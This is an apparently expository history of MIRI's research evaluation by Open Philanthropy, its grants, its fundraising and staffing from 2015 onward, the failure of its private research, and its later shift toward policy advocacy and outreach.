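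One objection to the comparison with a student is that a student in an established field begins with questions that others have already made precise, while much of MIRI's work was an attempt to find such questions. MIRI made this point about *Asymptotic Convergence*, whose proof had taken less than a week. It thought the impressive step was Garrabrant's recognition of what existing theories of ideal reasoning lacked. Still, MIRI had nominated these results as particularly noteworthy, and several people had produced them.

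The HOL paper was the exception. Higher-order logic (HOL) is a formal language in which software can check proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar built a way to use it to reason about programs that check proofs about other proof-checking programs, down to any chosen depth. Because of Gödel's theorem, each level has to assume the existence of one more enormous set than the level whose proofs it accepts. The external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) estimated that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on an actual program that updates itself.

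One adviser thought the HOL paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. The adviser expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and so doubted they would face the problem the paper addresses.

*Inductive Coherence* drew a different criticism. An external reviewer saw no reason for a decision-maker to want these particular properties, and suspected that a reasoner with limited time could never tell how close its current probabilities were to their final values. An adviser added that a system can miss a pattern and still be safe if it stays suitably uncertain. A system with the right long-run properties might also be confidently wrong when it has to act. Both points apply to logical induction too.

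The adviser pointed to work on Q-learning, a popular way of training AI systems through rewards, as a better example to follow. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and researchers had recently found a correction that also improved performance. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed that this kind of work was worth focusing on, but thought machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it. He expected MIRI to add more by working on problems those researchers would neglect.

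Soares traced most of the disagreement to two beliefs. He thought it would be much harder to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. He used logic because it was the simplest setting for studying a reasoner that cannot work out every consequence of what it knows, but he did not expect advanced AI to be based on logic.

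The belief that research could change the kind of AI that comes first now looks doubtful. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within twenty years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. By 2017 MIRI's staff had, on average, moderately raised their estimates of the chance of human-level general AI before 2035. They also gave more weight to scenarios in which it resembled existing machine learning. Halfway through the advisers' twenty years, which end in 2036, the leading AI systems still rely on deep learning.

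### What Soares expected from the reviewers

Before the reviews began, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his probabilities for how the external reviewers would respond to each paper. He added that he hadn't thought hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two critical reviews, one reporting gaps in the proof |
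| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| HOL paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | Strongly favourable |

He correctly predicted that the two precursors of logical induction would not interest most readers, and that reviewers would fault *Asymptotic Convergence* for ignoring standard simplifications. But he had given the best-reviewed paper only a 10% chance of a good review.

Soares had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One external reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* said the main proof had several problems that left the result unestablished but could probably be fixed with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. The other external reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, and Soares agreed with nearly all of that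 review.

The reviewer who found the gaps wondered why the paper did not use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied, convincingly, that this method fails on the paper's own example, in which whole batches of answers depend on a single fact. The method counts each answer as new evidence, so by the end of a batch it assigns near-certainty to a pattern that reflects only that one fact.

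Soares largely agreed with the critics about the significance of the two precursors. He found neither compelling alone and had counted them as one result, because their value lay in the conflict between their methods. This makes MIRI's grades for 2015 look generous, since it gave logical uncertainty a 5 that year and the outside reviewers who read the papers saw little of significance in them. The 5 is easier to defend in hindsight, given what the papers led to.

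Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had a more radical objection to this kind of review. In comments he wrote beforehand, he argued that if a MIRI solution looks hard, MIRI is probably still confused about the problem. He said that techniques people can eventually use in a safe AI will have simple cores, and that reviewers will believe they could have thought of them. On this view, MIRI has little reason to be pleased that reviewers admired the HOL paper or worried that they were indifferent to the others. But reviewers would be just as indifferent to simple ideas with no value, so MIRI would need some other way to show outsiders that it was making progress. Open Philanthropy reported that it knew of no compelling alternative to what it was already doing.

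### The two grants

Despite these doubts, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It declined to give $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Its staff thought any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose an amount to signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it.

Open Philanthropy based much of its case for the grant on considerations other than MIRI's papers. It was unsure of its own judgement, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. It credited MIRI with describing the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention. It wanted more people and more approaches in the field, and hoped that MIRI's machine learning agenda would produce better work.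 It also wanted to compensate MIRI for the staff time the evaluation had taken. However, it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

In its review, MIRI thanks Dewey and Nick Beckstead, the two Open Philanthropy officers who investigated the grant, for recommending MIRI to individual donors late in 2016. It also thanks Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute and the investment analyst Ben Hoskin.

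In the October session, Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's research communications, said that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered *Logical Induction* important and that the agent foundations agenda had received one of the larger grants from the Future of Life Institute. But he also said that MIRI's decision theory had no significant public endorsement from leading decision theorists.

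In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support sooner than it had expected and raised it to $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found a comparable researcher so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

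Open Philanthropy said that it would not normally make such a grant on the strength of one review. The balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but it now saw a "much more robust" case that the research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable. A funder could support an unusual line of work for that reason and still think it would probably fail.

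The renewal also settled two bets. Gregory Lewis, who had found parts of the 2016 evaluation "fairly damning", had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would take a more favourable view of MIRI's research. Lewis lost, and Shulman directed the money to MIRI. According to *Bet Payoff 1*, Lewis had also bet that within two years Open Philanthropy would report neither greater confidence in MIRI's impact nor a larger grant, and he lost after four months.

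## Fundraising, staff and what became of the growth plan

MIRI raised $2,285,200 in 2016, 44% more than the $1,584,109 it raised in 2015. In MIRI's review, Bourgon names four large sources. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000, and Blake Borgeson, a computational biologist who later joined MIRI's board, gave $300,000. MIRI received $93,548 through Raising for Effective Giving, a charity founded by poker players, and $83,309 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies.

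Without the Open Philanthropy grant, the increase is only about 13%. 2015 was also unusual, because MIRI received a one-time gift of $219,000 from an anonymous donor and $166,943 in grants from the Future of Life Institute, according to Malo Bourgon's review of that year. If the anonymous gift, the Open Philanthropy grant and Borgeson's donation are all excluded, the increase is about 9%.

In January 2016, MIRI estimated that it would need an income of close to $2 million a year by mid-2017 to support a team of about ten full-time researchers. Bourgon says the 2016 total preliminarily met that goal, assuming MIRI could sustain it. But without Open Philanthropy's one-year grant, MIRI would have raised only $1.79 million.

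MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2016 gives nearly the same total for contributions, $2,277,661. Investment income, book sales and other items brought revenue to $2,358,852. MIRI spent $1,764,736, about 65% of it on research. It ended the year with net assets of $3,103,359, equal to about 21 months of spending at that rate.

### One fundraiser instead of two

MIRI usually held one fundraiser in summer and another in winter, but in 2016 it tried holding just one, from 16 September to 31 October. It began with enough money for about 14 months and set three targets (MIRI, 2016). With $750,000 it could carry out its growth plans, though cautiously. With $1 million it could take more risks in hiring, but might end up with less than a year's funding left. With $1.25 million it could grow faster than expected without that danger.

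The fundraiser raised $595,947, MIRI's second-highest total to date but about $154,000 below the lowest target. Donors then gave about $430,000 in December, more than in December 2014 or December 2015, when MIRI had run winter fundraisers.

Bourgon's explanation is that existing donors had waited until the end of the year. Apart from the Open Philanthropy grant, the mix of donors looked much the same throughout 2016, with no surge of new donors late in the year. The totals also fit this explanation, since the fundraiser and December together brought in about $1.03 million, compared with $960,159 from the two fundraisers of 2015.

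However, MIRI was still asking for donations. In a year-end newsletter, it credited an "informal November/December fundraising push" with about $450,000. It had also added a note to the autumn appeal saying that gifts in December and January would have an especially large effect on its plans. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what donors would do in a winter without any appeal.

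MIRI had misjudged when its donors would give. It had expected about four fifths of donations to come during the fundraiser and one fifth outside it. On that assumption, the $595,947 raised in the fundraiser would be followed by only about $149,000 before the next one, but MIRI received three times that in two months.

In April 2017, MIRI noted that it had still needed to spend staff time on fundraising at the end of 2016, and thought it might well go back to two fundraisers a year. Instead, it held one annual fundraiser in December 2017. This time it assumed that only a third of its donations over roughly the next year, excluding Open Philanthropy's, would arrive during the campaign.

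### Who the donors were

MIRI had 571 donors in 2016, up from 491 in 2015. About 220 of the 2015 donors (45%) gave again, which is a normal rate for American charities, but by value MIRI retained 89% of the 2015 donors' giving, against a national average of 46%. About 350 of the 2016 donors had given nothing the year before.

The two rates can differ so much only if the donors who left had given little or those who stayed gave more, and probably both happened. The anonymous donor's $219,000 was 14% of the 2015 total, so if that donor did not return, others must have given more for the rate to reach 89%.

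Bourgon takes the figures as a sign of unusually strong support from returning donors. They also suggest that MIRI relied on a fairly small group of large donors, while most of its smaller donors changed from year to year. MIRI already knew this was a risk, since its income from returning donors had fallen in 2015, partly because the investor Peter Thiel stopped giving.

### Seven researchers and a goal of ten

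When the review came out in March 2017, MIRI had seven research fellows and assistant fellows. It had set a goal of about ten in mid-2015, and Bourgon now expected to reach it in three to four months. MIRI had also aimed in 2015 to hire one or two specialists in type theory, a family of formal languages for writing programs and proofs. Bourgon put off hiring them for at least six more months so that MIRI could concentrate on its core team.

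MIRI's budget grew from $1.65 million in 2015 to $1.75 million in 2016, and it planned to spend $2.1–2.5 million in 2017. Hiring was already a constraint in 2016, when MIRI spent less than planned because it took on fewer researchers than expected. It also lost a $75,000 grant for a project with Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell because nobody filled the research post in time.

According to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff had joined the research team full-time. But Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor, two of the three researchers assigned to AAMLS, had left. If there were no other changes, MIRI then had nine researchers, one short of the goal. In December, MIRI (2017) reported that higher turnover had left it with fewer additional researchers than budgeted. It spent about $2.1 million that year, at the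 bottom of the planned range.

### Private research and a cryptocurrency boom

MIRI's plans had also changed. In April 2017 it said it was keeping its new exploratory research private because the results might help others build general AI sooner, leaving less time to work on alignment. Keeping it private also meant researchers didn't have to weigh that risk for each new result.

MIRI's funding was now growing much faster than its research staff. It raised $5,849,500 in 2017, more than two and a half times the 2016 total, and about 42% of it came in cryptocurrency. An anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum, gave $764,970. Open Philanthropy paid the first $1.25 million of its three-year grant. According to MIRI (2018), 341 donors gave $2.5 million in the December fundraiser, double the highest target.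 Even without cryptocurrency, MIRI raised about $3.4 million that year, about 50% more than in 2016.

In 2016 MIRI had planned to grow gradually to 13–17 researchers and a budget of $3–4 million, then stop growing. It now aimed to hire about ten more research staff within two years, mostly software engineers, because it thought they would be easier to find than researchers who could work very independently. MIRI expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, but it spent $3.7 million and $6.1 million.

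The figures below for 2015 to 2024 come from MIRI's tax filings, collected on ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page. Those for 2025 come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*.

| Year | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
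| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 |
| 2025 | 4.58 | 7.66 | 12.37 |

### "Largely failed"

The private research that most excited Soares sought a practical basis for AI that people could align. It was meant to avoid gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. They had lost hope partly because progress seemed too slow, given how soon they thought general AI might arrive. Some staff left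 MIRI, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

This judgement did not cover the agent foundations research that had produced logical induction. MIRI had continued that research alongside the new projects, and it named a new framework by Garrabrant and another by Kosoy and Alex Appel as its most interesting public results of 2020. Outsiders have little basis for judging or learning from the failed project because MIRI kept most of the work private, whereas Open Philanthropy had been able to send the earlier papers to reviewers. MIRI spent $19.5 million on all its activities from 2017 to 2020.

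MIRI's highest income was $25.6 million in 2021, the year after Soares's announcement. This allowed it to spend more than it received in each of the next four years. *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave to MIRI in 2018 and 2021 among its contributors.

### From research to public warning

Bourgon became chief executive in 2023 and set out a new strategy at the start of 2024, which gave policy and communications a higher priority than research. MIRI wanted governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. OpenAI's GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings about extinction.

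One colleague dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. They wanted more technical work that could support safety standards, and thought persuading AI companies and scientists was more promising than seeking substantial regulation within three years.

MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that it was parting with the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, who had led the work on logical induction. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separately funded group, but decided against both. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet found funding.

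Jeremy Gillen later announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni would continue the research at an organisation called Resolution.

MIRI's spending on outreach rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to $3.80 million in 2025, while its spending on research fell from $3.25 million to $1.76 million. Advertising alone rose from $250 to $350,309. Much of the outreach effort went into *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

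MIRI (2025) described two teams, one for governance and one for communications, which had about seven full-time staff. The governance team studies questions such as how to monitor AI chips and enforce an international halt, and MIRI budgets most of that team's costs as research. MIRI still supports "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It did not know how many of its earlier donors would support the new work. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million. The 155 who had given before provided 62% of it. More than two thirds of the money arrived on or after 25 December.

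The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, added $1.6 million in matching money. MIRI calls the combined $3.4 million its largest fundraiser, although donors themselves had given more in December 2017.

Two much larger gifts followed early in 2026. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder behind Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Before the gifts arrived, MIRI had projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research.
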